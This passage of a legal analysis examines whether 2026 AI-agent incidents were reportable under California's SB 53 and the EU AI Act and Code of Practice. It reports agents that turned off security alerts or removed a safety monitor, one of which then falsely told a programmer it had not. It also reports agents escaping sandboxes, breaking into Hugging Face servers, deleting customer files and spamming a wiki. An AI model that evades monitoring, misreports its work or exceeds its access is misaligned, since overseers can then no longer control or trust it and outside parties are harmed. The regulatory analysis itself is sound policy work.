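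The first happened on 3 October. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*, a staff member asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to create evaluation tasks from employee feedback collected on Slack, a workplace chat app, and told it not to send any messages about the task. The agent treated that instruction as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team.

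Three days later, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed a safety monitor while copying existing code, then wrongly claimed it had not (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*). The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

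This case avoids several of the difficulties in the Hugging Face case. The agents were doing ordinary internal work, so the exemption for evaluations does not apply. The first agent was writing evaluation tasks, but it was not being evaluated itself. The agents also literally interfered with monitoring. The person who received the false answer worked for the developer, so the question of whether an automated scorer counts as OpenAI does not arise.

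The two cases differ on deception. The GPT-6.1 Sol agent interpreted an instruction too broadly and silenced the alerts, but the published accounts do not report that it lied to anyone. Silencing alerts can be a form of concealment, though on these facts it looks more like a misreading of the instruction.

Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that the Astra agent lied, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*, which takes the quotation from The Verge. The agent's statement was false, but it may not have been a lie, since language models often misreport their own work by mistake. OpenAI's account gives Williams some support. The company says that both agents "considered whether monitoring safeguards should be preserved" before they weakened them, which makes it less likely that the Astra agent forgot it had removed the monitor.

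The order of events complicates the case because the agent removed the monitor before it gave the false answer, so the lie did not help with the removal. But if the programmer had believed the answer, the software would have kept running without a monitor. Deceiving someone so that monitoring stays off seems close enough to using deception to subvert it.

The remaining criterion is an increase in catastrophic risk, and the October cases meet it much less clearly than the July attack. OpenAI did not class them among its most severe incidents, and Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, notes that the company listed no outside party as affected. Losing one monitor does not make 50 deaths much more likely, but a general tendency to evade monitoring might, because developers rely on monitoring to catch every other kind of misbehaviour and both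 models were already available to the public.

OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation for the behaviour and is developing tests to find out whether its models have such a tendency. If the tests later showed a tendency to evade monitoring, the October cases would look like early signs of it, and the 15-day reporting period would arguably start when OpenAI understood this. Based on what OpenAI had published by 20 October, the Astra case probably meets every condition except the last.

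OpenAI made its public disclosure 17 days after the first case and 14 days after the second. The press accounts do not give the date on which the company discovered either case. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI also filed a report with Cal OES, which would be confidential.

### Cal OES's verdict on the Hugging Face attack

At the hearing on 10 August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, asked whether Cal OES had received any reports through its SB 53 portal. Jonathan Snow, the office's deputy director for homeland security, replied that it was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents but that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold". He added that she had said so herself. Earlier he had told the committees that the state knew of the incidents through voluntary public disclosure, not because of a legal duty to report.

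Snow did not go through the four categories. Bauer-Kahan then summed up the conditions as a computing threshold, a spending threshold, and death or injury to 50 people or $1 billion in damage, and he did not correct her. Her summary leaves out deception and the loss-of-control category, for which a single injury is enough. The spending threshold does not apply to incident reports, which frontier developers of any size must file.

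The committees' briefing paper has similar gaps. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) tells members that developers must report incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damages, but does not mention the deception category. Cal OES may have analysed that category in private, but the exchange about the threshold does not show that anyone had considered it, even though it was the only category that might have applied.

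Snow's statement also came 16 days before Wijk and colleagues published their findings about falsified transcripts. Cal OES has since given Mission Local a more general reason, that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is true, but it does not address whether the agents deceived OpenAI. The company was more cautious than the state, and Lindsay told the hearing that he could not definitively classify the event under the law until OpenAI had finished its investigation.

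Earlier in the hearing, Bauer-Kahan had said while questioning the witnesses from OpenAI and Anthropic that the law leaves "gaping holes". As she reads it, California might never hear about a very serious cyberattack that caused less than $1 billion in damage. After Snow gave Cal OES's verdict, she asked him whether the thresholds gave the state enough information. He said his office was still evaluating them and would work with the legislature if they needed to change. She replied that the state would probably learn more from the companies' voluntary accounts than from SB 53 reports.

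Other critics compare SB 53 with SB 1047, Wiener's earlier, stricter bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack, though he had told KQED in July that he still thought SB 53 was strong. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said SB 1047 would have let the state start setting up mandatory audits.

It is hard to know how SB 1047 would have worked in practice. The July 2025 version of SB 53 is a closer comparison, because it was the same bill two months before the legislature passed it. Under that version, property damage was enough to require a loss-of-control report, and reporting deception required no evidence of increased risk. Bauer-Kahan's complaint is therefore about the September amendments.

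Cal OES may not be the final judge of what was reportable, because the Attorney General enforces SB 53. He sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", according to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast. The article describes a public nuisance claim, not a claim that OpenAI failed to report an incident. But proving that allegation would establish much of what the deception category requires.

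### Deadlines and penalty

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident to Cal OES, but only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Section 22757.13 lets a developer file an amended report if it learns more later. This partly answers the trade groups' complaint that a company may not know all the facts after 15 days.

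The 24-hour rule applies only when an event that is already a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk. If an agent has escaped and is about to shut down a hospital's power, this is not a reportable loss of control until somebody is hurt, and on a literal reading the 24-hour duty has not begun.

The drafting history probably explains the gap. The Assembly committee proposed the 24-hour rule in July 2025, when property damage alone could make a loss of control reportable and theft of model weights was reportable without any harm. An incident could then easily be reportable before anyone was in danger. Lawmakers kept the rule when they narrowed the categories in September, but the narrowing removed most of the situations in which the rule could give an early warning.

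The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, as *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes. The September amendments cut the maximum from $10 million. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, but the trade groups called the penalty excessive for what might be a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes.

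The report must also explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. This is awkward for a developer that is unsure whether to report, because reporting a doubtful case of deception means arguing that its own model deceived it and became more dangerous.

### Changes in 2026

As of late 2026, the four categories appear unchanged since Newsom signed the law. In August OpenAI was still asking California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The legislature passed an AI bill that month, SB 813, but it deals with testing. By January 2028, the state must certify independent organisations that can test frontier models, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Newsom also announced an AI cyber defence programme in August to help protect public agencies and infrastructure,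 but it does not concern developers' reports.

SB 53 has a built-in review of who must report, but the review does not cover the four categories of incident they must report. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The legislature would need to pass another law to change the four categories, although Newsom's office and Snow have both defended SB 53 as a law designed to be updated.

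Federal rules might provide a way around this. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's, and a developer may then choose to follow that instead. On 16 October three federal bodies published voluntary practices for handling an "SI control incident" (SI stands for super intelligence). According to The Vanguard USA, the term covers significant uninstructed actions by agents that compromise the controls their operator has set. The definition doesn't require injury or damage, so the Hugging Face attack would easily fit it. But the practices deal with managing such incidents, and Cal OES could designate them only if they also set a standard for reporting. Even then, a developer could keep to California's narrower definition.

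## European Union: which kinds of harm make an incident serious

Under the EU's AI Act, a provider must report a "serious incident", and whether an event qualifies depends on the harm it led to. The Act has no counterpart to California's deception category, but its list of harms is broader than California's, and most of them can happen without anybody getting hurt.

Under Article 3(49), an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of these:

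- (a) somebody's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- (b) a disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible;
- (c) a breach of duties in EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights;
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of these terms are undefined or vague, and companies have complained that this makes it hard to plan for reporting.

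### Two duties, one definition

Two articles of the Act use the definition, and they bind different companies.

| | Article 73 | Article 55(1)(c) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Providers of systemic-risk models |
| Who receives the report | Market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
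| Deadline in the Act | 15 days after the provider becomes aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" affecting people in several countries | "Without undue delay" |
| Status in October 2026 | Postponed | In force |

Article 55(1)(c) is the duty that matters now for OpenAI or Anthropic. The AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

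The EU has postponed its rules on high-risk systems through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The new deadlines are December 2027 for systems with sensitive uses and August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*. Article 73 places a duty on providers of high-risk systems, so in practice it has little to apply to until the other high-risk rules take effect. Somebody could still argue that the delay does not cover Article 73 itself, because it is in a separate chapter, on monitoring products after sale. The article also covers only systems "placed on the Union market", according to the text reproduced in DATUREX's *Reporting of serious incidents*.

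The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* is the most detailed official reading of the definition and its four harms. It covers only high-risk systems and expressly excludes the duty on general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) opened a consultation on it on 26 September 2025. At the end of May 2026 that page still offered only the draft, and it is not clear that the Commission has adopted a final version since. The draft is unfinished, with ellipses in several places where examples should be. Its readings do not bind a court, and they apply to general-purpose models only by analogy.

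### "Incident or malfunctioning"

The Act defines "serious incident" but not "incident". The European Commission describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance, and a malfunction as any function that does not perform as intended or as described in the provider's technical documentation. It does not want companies to distinguish strictly between the two. Its examples include misclassifications, temporary downtime and "unexpected system behaviour".

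Nearly every loss-of-control event is at least unexpected behaviour, so this part of the definition excludes very few of them. An agent that leaves its sandbox has malfunctioned in this sense even if it does nothing afterwards.

### "Directly or indirectly leads to"

The European Commission considers an incident to have caused a harm if the harm would not have occurred, in the form it took, without the incident. This includes harm from secondary effects. In one of the draft's examples, an AI system misreads a medical image, a doctor relies on the misreading and chooses the wrong treatment, and the patient suffers. The misreading counts as a cause even though the doctor chose the treatment. By the same logic, if an escaped agent posted a company's passwords on a public page and a criminal used them to wipe the company's records, the agent's action would have indirectly led to the loss.

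Under the draft, a provider must report if its system is likely to have caused the harm, even without proof. But "leads to" requires that the harm has happened, so a near miss does not qualify.

The European Commission would also treat a system as the cause of harm only when people use it for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. This would exclude harm from users' own unexpected errors. OpenAI could argue that the exclusion covers the files GPT-5.6 Sol deleted, because customers had given the model too much access. But the company had warned of such deletions beforehand, so it could hardly call them unforeseeable.

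*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the draft for assuming that one system causes one incident. It gives the example of pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to one another and pushed prices up although nobody had arranged it. The Hugging Face attack raises a similar problem. About 700 agents took part, and the break-in would probably have happened without any particular one of them, so on a strict reading no single agent caused it. Treating all of one developer's agents as a single system solves this, but if the agents belonged to several companies, each company could say that its own agents made no difference.

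### Serious harm to health

This category includes bodily injury and, according to the European Commission, serious psychological disease, meaning a disease that keeps a person from significant life activities. A company that has established only that nobody was physically injured has therefore not fully ruled out harm in this category.

### Critical infrastructure: serious and irreversible

Critical infrastructure means, roughly, any facility, equipment, network or system needed to provide an essential service. The Act sets no threshold for a serious disruption, but the European Commission suggests three signs: an imminent threat to life or physical safety, the destruction of key infrastructure, or disruption of social and economic activities. The third is so broad that almost any long outage would qualify.

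The second condition, that the disruption be irreversible, excludes far more than the first. The draft's examples include damage that requires rebuilding physical infrastructure, and a power substation that would take years to repair or replace. Losing or corrupting essential records, such as patients' files, civil registers or payment records, can also count if they can't be reliably restored. An agent could therefore cause this category of harm without damaging any equipment, by deleting a hospital's patient records and their backups.

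The condition excludes serious disruptions that are temporary. If an agent cuts off a city's electricity for six hours and nobody is hurt, the event is not a serious incident under this category, because the disruption ends when the power comes back. The power company would probably still have to notify the authorities under the EU's network-security directive, NIS2, which covers incidents that are merely capable of causing severe disruption. If it is still unclear after two days whether the damage is permanent, the European Commission wants providers of high-risk AI systems to send an initial report.

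The draft removes much of this category for high-risk systems that help run infrastructure. Where other EU law already imposes an equivalent reporting duty, only fundamental-rights incidents remain reportable under Article 73. This is hard to reconcile with the draft's earlier explanation of when an incident reported under NIS2 is also a serious incident under the AI Act.

### Fundamental rights, and reading other people's data

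The category for fundamental rights is the only one of the four without the word "serious", so read literally it would cover even a single breach of one person's rights. The European Commission rejects that reading, because Article 73 is about serious incidents and authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. It would require reports only of infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale" (the Charter is the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights). Its examples are recruitment software that excludes people by ethnicity or gender, credit scoring that rejects people from certain neighbourhoods, and face or fingerprint recognition that often misidentifies people of some ethnic backgrounds.

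Industry wanted a filter of this kind. BSA (2025), a software trade association, told the consultation that reporting should focus on genuinely serious harms. But the phrase "on a large scale" comes from the Commission, not Article 3(49). The OECD's definition of a serious AI incident is otherwise very similar, but it requires a "serious" violation of human rights or a "serious" breach of the laws that protect them. The EU's lawmakers left that word out, and a court might conclude that they did so deliberately.

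An agent that reads personal data without permission may infringe such an obligation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) exists to protect a fundamental right, since the Charter guarantees the protection of personal data. The European Commission also accepts that privacy belongs in this category. One of its examples is a tool that infers people's genetic predispositions from their pharmacy purchases and raises their insurance premiums without their consent.

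The harder part is to identify which obligation was broken and which company broke it. The GDPR requires a legal ground for handling personal data, but this duty falls mainly on whoever decides why and how to use the data. A developer whose agent got into another company's customer records without being told to can say that it decided neither. The owner of the records has a duty to keep them secure, but a company can be hacked despite adequate security. Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox* argues that the rules on notifying data breaches apply as usual when the intruder is an AI agent. Even if the victim must notify the breach, this does not establish that anyone infringed an obligation.

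Reading personal data without permission probably meets the wording of Article 3(49) in most cases, because at least one of the two companies will usually have breached a duty, and the article does not specify whose duty. If the Commission's filter applies, the number of people affected also matters. An agent that opened one employee's file would fall below the threshold and one that copied a health insurer's whole database would exceed it, but the draft gives no number for cases in between.

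Whether there was an infringement in the Hugging Face case therefore depends mainly on what was in the private file and the dataset rows that the agents copied. If they held information about identifiable people, there is an argument for an infringement, though its scale makes the argument weak.

The agents also copied private code. Unlike the OECD's definition, the EU's does not expressly include intellectual property rights, but the Charter protects them. A provider could not safely assume that stolen code falls outside this category, although none of the Commission's examples resembles it.

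### Property: deleted data and compromised servers

The threshold for property damage is much lower than California's $1 billion. The European Commission would treat damage as serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose. The amount of money is not decisive, though the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price. If an agent ruined a €20,000 factory machine, that could be a serious incident, whereas the same loss would be about 50,000 times too small in California. Other factors are whether the damage is permanent, whether it affects people's livelihoods, whether it spreads to related operations, and whether the property has cultural or historical significance. According to a footnote, seriousness also generally depends on scale and monetary value, so a broken €30 router would presumably not be enough.

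Neither the Act nor the draft defines property. A server is property, but a compromised server is usually not damaged in the ordinary sense. Its owner has to take it offline, wipe it and reinstall the software, and then it works as before. The owner cannot safely use the server while an intruder controls it, which supports calling the compromise harm. But that loss of use is temporary, and permanence is one of the Commission's factors for deciding whether harm is serious. No published account of the July attack mentions equipment that Hugging Face had to replace. The compromise of the servers alone was probably not serious harm to property.

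It is less clear whether deleting data counts as harm to property. The draft's wording fits physical goods best, since a company's own database has no purchase price. Its one example of lost records comes under critical infrastructure, which might suggest that the European Commission did not think of data as property. But the Commission wants to align with the OECD wherever possible, and the OECD's explanatory notes count even an organisation's financial losses as harm to property. The test of use also works quite well for data, because a firm cannot use a customer database that no longer exists.

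If burning a paper archive is serious harm to property, permanently deleting a digital one probably is too. It makes sense for a provider to assume that data loss counts if the data cannot be recovered and a business depends on it, but not if there is a recent backup. Among the events of 2026, the deletions by GPT-5.6 Sol are the best candidate for this category, because they affected paying customers of a released model. Whether any of them was serious depends on what those customers could restore.

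Harm to the environment needs less interpretation, because the European Commission borrows from existing EU laws on damage to protected species and habitats, water and land. Whether the harm is serious depends on the earlier condition of the place, how far the damage extends, how long it lasts and whether nature or people can reverse it. None of the 2026 events comes close to meeting this test, but an agent that poisoned a river by opening the wrong valve at a chemical plant could meet it even if nobody was hurt.

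### A definition for systems and a duty on models

Article 3(49) refers to an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system, but Article 55 binds the provider of a model. A model is the trained component, and it becomes a system when somebody adds other parts, such as a chat window or tools. The European Commission acknowledges that the definition covers only systems, and it refers model providers to the Code of Practice and to separate guidelines. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* calls the mismatch a contradiction and attributes it to the late and much-debated addition of general-purpose models to the Act.

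Most loss-of-control events involve a system as well as a model. A model cannot post on a wiki or enter a server until somebody connects it to tools and runs it, which makes it part of a system. OpenAI's agents were systems in this sense, and OpenAI provided the model inside them.

The gap causes more trouble when the system belongs to somebody else. If a small software company builds an agent on Anthropic's model and the agent destroys a customer's archive, the malfunctioning system belongs to that company, not Anthropic. Article 55 requires Anthropic to "keep track of" serious incidents as well as report them, which would make little sense if the duty covered only Anthropic's own products. So Anthropic probably has to report what it learns about such an event, but it may never hear of it.

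Theft of a model's weights can be reportable even if no system has malfunctioned and none of the four harms has occurred. The Commission's reporting template for models sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

### When none of the four harms has occurred

An event that led to none of the four harms is not a serious incident under Article 3(49). For example, an agent that escapes its sandbox, browses the internet and then stops has malfunctioned, but the malfunction has not led to any of those harms.

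The German wiki incident comes close to this. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, compares the incident with each of the four harms and finds no clear match. Nobody died, infrastructure kept running, no published account indicates a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, and filling a neglected wiki with agents' messages falls far short of serious harm to property. Hennis writes for a training company, not a regulator, but the conclusion looks right, and each step is easy to check against the public facts.

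OpenAI nevertheless filed a report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission has not named the provision under which the company filed it, and companies can report out of caution, so the filing is weak evidence that the law required a report.

OpenAI did not file a formal report about RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*. Independent researchers say OpenAI's agents targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI says its agents used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempt. Even if the researchers are right, an attempt that damaged nothing and exposed nobody's data would not meet the definition of a serious incident.

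Euractiv infers from OpenAI's choices that the company may read the duty narrowly, partly because it believes OpenAI did not report the wiki incident either. That belief seems to be mistaken, since a named Commission spokesperson had confirmed eleven days earlier that OpenAI did report the incident. It is therefore less clear that OpenAI has a pattern of not reporting.

The Hugging Face attack is more likely to qualify, because outsiders lost control of private data and code. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider it reportable, though they warn that future incidents may not be. OpenAI reported it. Some lawyers think the Act does not apply to accidents during testing, because its research exemption covers testing, but a Commission official quoted by Stegmüller in *Hugging-Face-Hack* says that an escape that affects the EU market may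 fall under the Act.

The best argument that an escape causing no damage is still a "serious incident" rests on the difference between AI systems and models. The definition in Article 3(49) suits products such as recruitment software, whose failures harm particular people. Article 55 exists because of systemic risks, and The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* notes that providers must address the risk of AI acting outside human control. When a model breaks out of its developer's control, that risk has partly come true, even if nothing is damaged. The European Commission gives early warning as the first purpose of incident reporting, and waiting for damage delays the warning. On this argument, if the Commission's template can include stolen weights, "serious incident" must already have a wider meaning for models, and that meaning should cover a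 dangerous escape.

This is a good argument for amending the Act, but a weaker one about what the Act now requires. The definitions in Article 3 apply to the whole Act, and Article 55 has no definition of its own. Hennis notes that the fine for a general-purpose model provider can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover. A court would probably hesitate to uphold a fine for failing to report an event that the text does not cover.

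The nature of systemic risk could also raise the threshold for a serious incident under Article 55. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* observes that the Act describes systemic risks in the plural and on a larger scale, with phrases such as "major accidents". A provider could cite that wording to argue that Article 55 concerns larger harms than Article 73 does, whereas the contrary argument depends on the opposite reading.

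## European Union: the Code of Practice and models that were never released

Article 55 of the AI Act sets no form for an incident report and no deadline beyond "without undue delay". The Code of Practice supplies both for companies that sign it. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies only to providers of systemic-risk models, and Commitment 9 of that chapter covers incidents.

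### The categories and their deadlines

Commitment 9 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) groups events by what the model's involvement led to and sets a separate deadline for each group.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the exfiltration of model weights | 5 days |
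| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to mental or physical health; infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

A signatory counts the days from when it learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model played a part, even indirectly. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, which had begun on 10 July, so its five days to report would have ended on 25 July.

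The five-day category has no equivalent in the Act's definition of a serious incident. It matters most for events without physical harm, because it depends on a security breach, not on injury or a sum of money. An agent that breaks into a company's servers and copies its code has carried out a cyberattack even if it hurts nobody. The Code's glossary defines exfiltration as access to a model's weights or their transfer out of secure storage, whether by an outsider or by the model itself. A model that copied itself to a rented server would meet that definition before it did anything there.

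The Hugging Face attack clearly fits this category, since the agents took full control of at least one machine and downloaded private code. Anthropic's three break-ins are less certain. The Code does not define a serious breach, so whether they qualify depends on what the models reached. A failed attempt does not count, because the model's involvement must have led to a breach.

However, the glossary also provides that the Act's definition prevails for any term defined in Article 3 of the Act, including "serious incident". A signatory could therefore argue that Commitment 9 only sets deadlines for events that are already serious incidents under Article 3(49), and that a breach that led to none of the Act's four harms needs no report. The heading of the list, "Reporting timelines", supports this argument.

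On the other hand, under the list, signatories must report if their model led to a serious breach, with no further condition. Under a recital, the interpretation should also serve the assessment and mitigation of systemic risk. The narrow reading is probably still the safer prediction of a court's decision, because the glossary plainly puts the Act first. That weakens the argument that "serious incident" already has a wider meaning for models. But a company that signed the Code and then kept quiet about a model stealing its own weights would have trouble defending its silence in public.

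The choice of reading matters less for Hugging Face, because the loss of private code and data may count as one of the Act's harms under either reading. The choice matters most for a model that copies its weights to an outside server and then does nothing.

### What a report contains

An initial report gives the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the available evidence of its involvement, the company's response, and any action the company recommends to the authorities. The company can leave gaps if it records that it does not yet have the information, and it can provide its root cause analysis later. It must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

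The Commission published a template with matching fields on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. Companies can use it to show that they comply with Article 55. The Commission said the template would promote consistent and transparent reporting, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025). act legal notes that the template has no field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which it would have expected.

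The reporting form under Commitment 9 is also better suited to events that have already caused injury or loss. Reports are meant to cover the resulting harm and the affected group, so a company whose agent escaped and did nothing would have little to write there.

### Near misses

Unlike the Act, the Code mentions near misses. Signatories have to use information about them when they identify a model's systemic risks. If near misses suggest that a model's risks are no longer acceptable, signatories also have to reassess their Safety and Security Framework, the document that sets out how they manage systemic risks. Hennis adds that near misses can be a reason to update a Model Report, the safety file that a signatory sends to the AI Office before it releases a model.

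All of this assumes that the company tracks near misses, though no measure specifies how. The Code does not require a separate report for a near miss.

Hennis counts three mentions of near misses in the Code and overlooks a fourth, in Commitment 9 itself. A company reporting a serious incident must include any connected patterns it found while monitoring the model, and the Code gives data on near misses as an example. The initial report can omit these patterns. The AI Office may therefore learn about a near miss only after a related event has done harm, and perhaps not until the final report.

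If a near miss leads a company to change its Framework, the company must also give the AI Office access to the new version within five business days of approving it, along with a log of what changed and why. The AI Office could learn a good deal from these. This route is slower, though, because there is no fixed deadline for making the change.

Hennis also thinks that a monitoring method already named in the Code, watching public forums for patterns of use, would have caught the German wiki incident. This is a fair point about good practice but a weaker one about duty, because the method is one of eleven examples. Under the Code, this kind of monitoring also starts when a company places a model on the market, so it may not yet have applied if the wiki agents ran on models still in training, as Willison believes.

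### What signing changes

The published list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, but that chapter contains the reporting rules.

Signatories gain an easier way to show that they obey the Act, but the Code's stated objectives warn that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". A signatory could follow every measure and the AI Office could still conclude that Article 55 requires more. The encyclopedia article describes a stronger benefit, in which regulators assume that a company following the Code meets the corresponding legal requirements.

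Article 55 requires even a company that has not signed the Code to track, document and report serious incidents. The company may show compliance through other appropriate methods, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. It is not bound by the Code's five-day deadline or its category for cybersecurity breaches.

In practice, the AI Office would probably still compare a non-signatory with the signatories. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regards the Code's safety chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. A non-signatory that took two months to report a cyberattack would have to explain why that was "without undue delay" when its competitors had agreed to report one within five days.

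The Act sets the penalties, so they are the same for both groups. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and The Next Web notes that the Commission can also impose it for incomplete information. Missing a deadline in the Code is not automatically a breach of the Act, though it would be evidence against the provider.

### Does Article 55 reach a model used only inside the company?

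OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model that it never released. The Next Web reads Article 55's duties as beginning when a company places a model on the market. On that reading, OpenAI would not have to report to the AI Office about this model, however much damage it did.

The Act's wording gives this argument considerable support. Article 2(8) excludes from the Act research, testing and development that take place before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. If the prototype falls outside that definition, it cannot be a systemic-risk model either.

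Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, takes this view. He told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" and that its drafters had not foreseen agents escaping during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) includes his comments in its summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

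The contrary reading is based on the idea of a model's lifecycle. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines for providers of general-purpose models treat the lifecycle as beginning with the large pre-training run and including the provider's later work on the model, both before and after release. Under Commitment 9, signatories report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", and a recital to the Code expressly includes development before a model reaches the market. According to Arab48, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, also said in October that the Act's rules cover the lifecycle of models.

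This works well for a model that the company later releases. If an agent wipes somebody's database during training and the developer releases the same model three months later, the accident is part of that product's history, and the AI Office has an obvious interest in it. It works less well for a prototype that nobody intends to release, because the guidelines describe the life of a model on its way to the market. The Code probably doesn't fill this gap, because it defines "model" as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, which would exclude any model outside the Act's definition.

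Some internal use is not research, though, such as having an unreleased model answer customers' emails or write code for a company's products. Recital 97 of the Act says that the duties on models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. By implication, the duties may apply if either condition is not met. The recital adds that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Recitals guide interpretation and create no duties of their own, but a company that runs its business on an unreleased model could not safely assume that the Act's duties do not apply to it.

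The Commission has taken a position between these two readings. An official told Euronews anonymously that the Commission would not enforce the Act "in the testing phase". But the official thinks the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes from its test and affects the EU market, and gives the Hugging Face attack as an example. Euronews noted that Hugging Face operates worldwide and that the attack also affected customers in the EU, according to Bot Mutiny. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

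This is sensible policy, since an outsider's loss is the same whether or not the attacker was a commercial product, but it is harder to find in the text of the Act. The Act's test is whether a company placed a model on the market, which ordinarily means supplying it to somebody, and a model that breaks into a server in Europe has not been supplied to anyone. Scannell calls it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one that its developer had put into service, and a court could easily agree with him.

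OpenAI's case may never settle whether the Code exempts unreleased models, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack, was already on sale. The version used in the attack had reduced safeguards, but that probably makes no difference, since the Code treats versions with few or no safeguards as versions of the same model. So OpenAI had a reason to report the attack even if the prototype was exempt. Testing the exemption on its own would require an escape in which every agent ran on a model that the developer never released.

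The agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring in October 2026, by contrast, ran on released models doing internal work, so lack of release is not an obstacle. The difficulty is that neither event is known to have led to one of the Act's harms or to a break-in.

It can be hard for outsiders to tell even whether a particular model is on the EU market. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that in September the Commission declined to comment on which versions of the models were available in the EU.

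### OpenAI's report and the German wiki

On Monday 7 September 2026, three days after Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had used the German wiki, journalists asked the Commission about it. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that it took the incident very seriously. He confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, was examining it and remained in close contact with the company, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*. He also said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans to take.

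Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. Hennis notes that the Commission also did not name the provision under which OpenAI had filed it. The date matters because researchers suspect that OpenAI found the agents in June. If the 15-day category applied and the company knew in June, its deadline passed by mid-July. If it did not learn of the episode until August, a report in early September could have been on time.

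The report probably concerned the wiki, because Regnier mentioned the report while answering questions about the wiki, and most news outlets understood him that way. But the words that Swissinfo quotes do not identify the event that the report described, and OpenAI had also reported the Hugging Face attack. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* states that OpenAI did not report the wiki, and links to Euractiv's own coverage of the "tick-box" warning in support. The Commission has not published a statement that settles the question.

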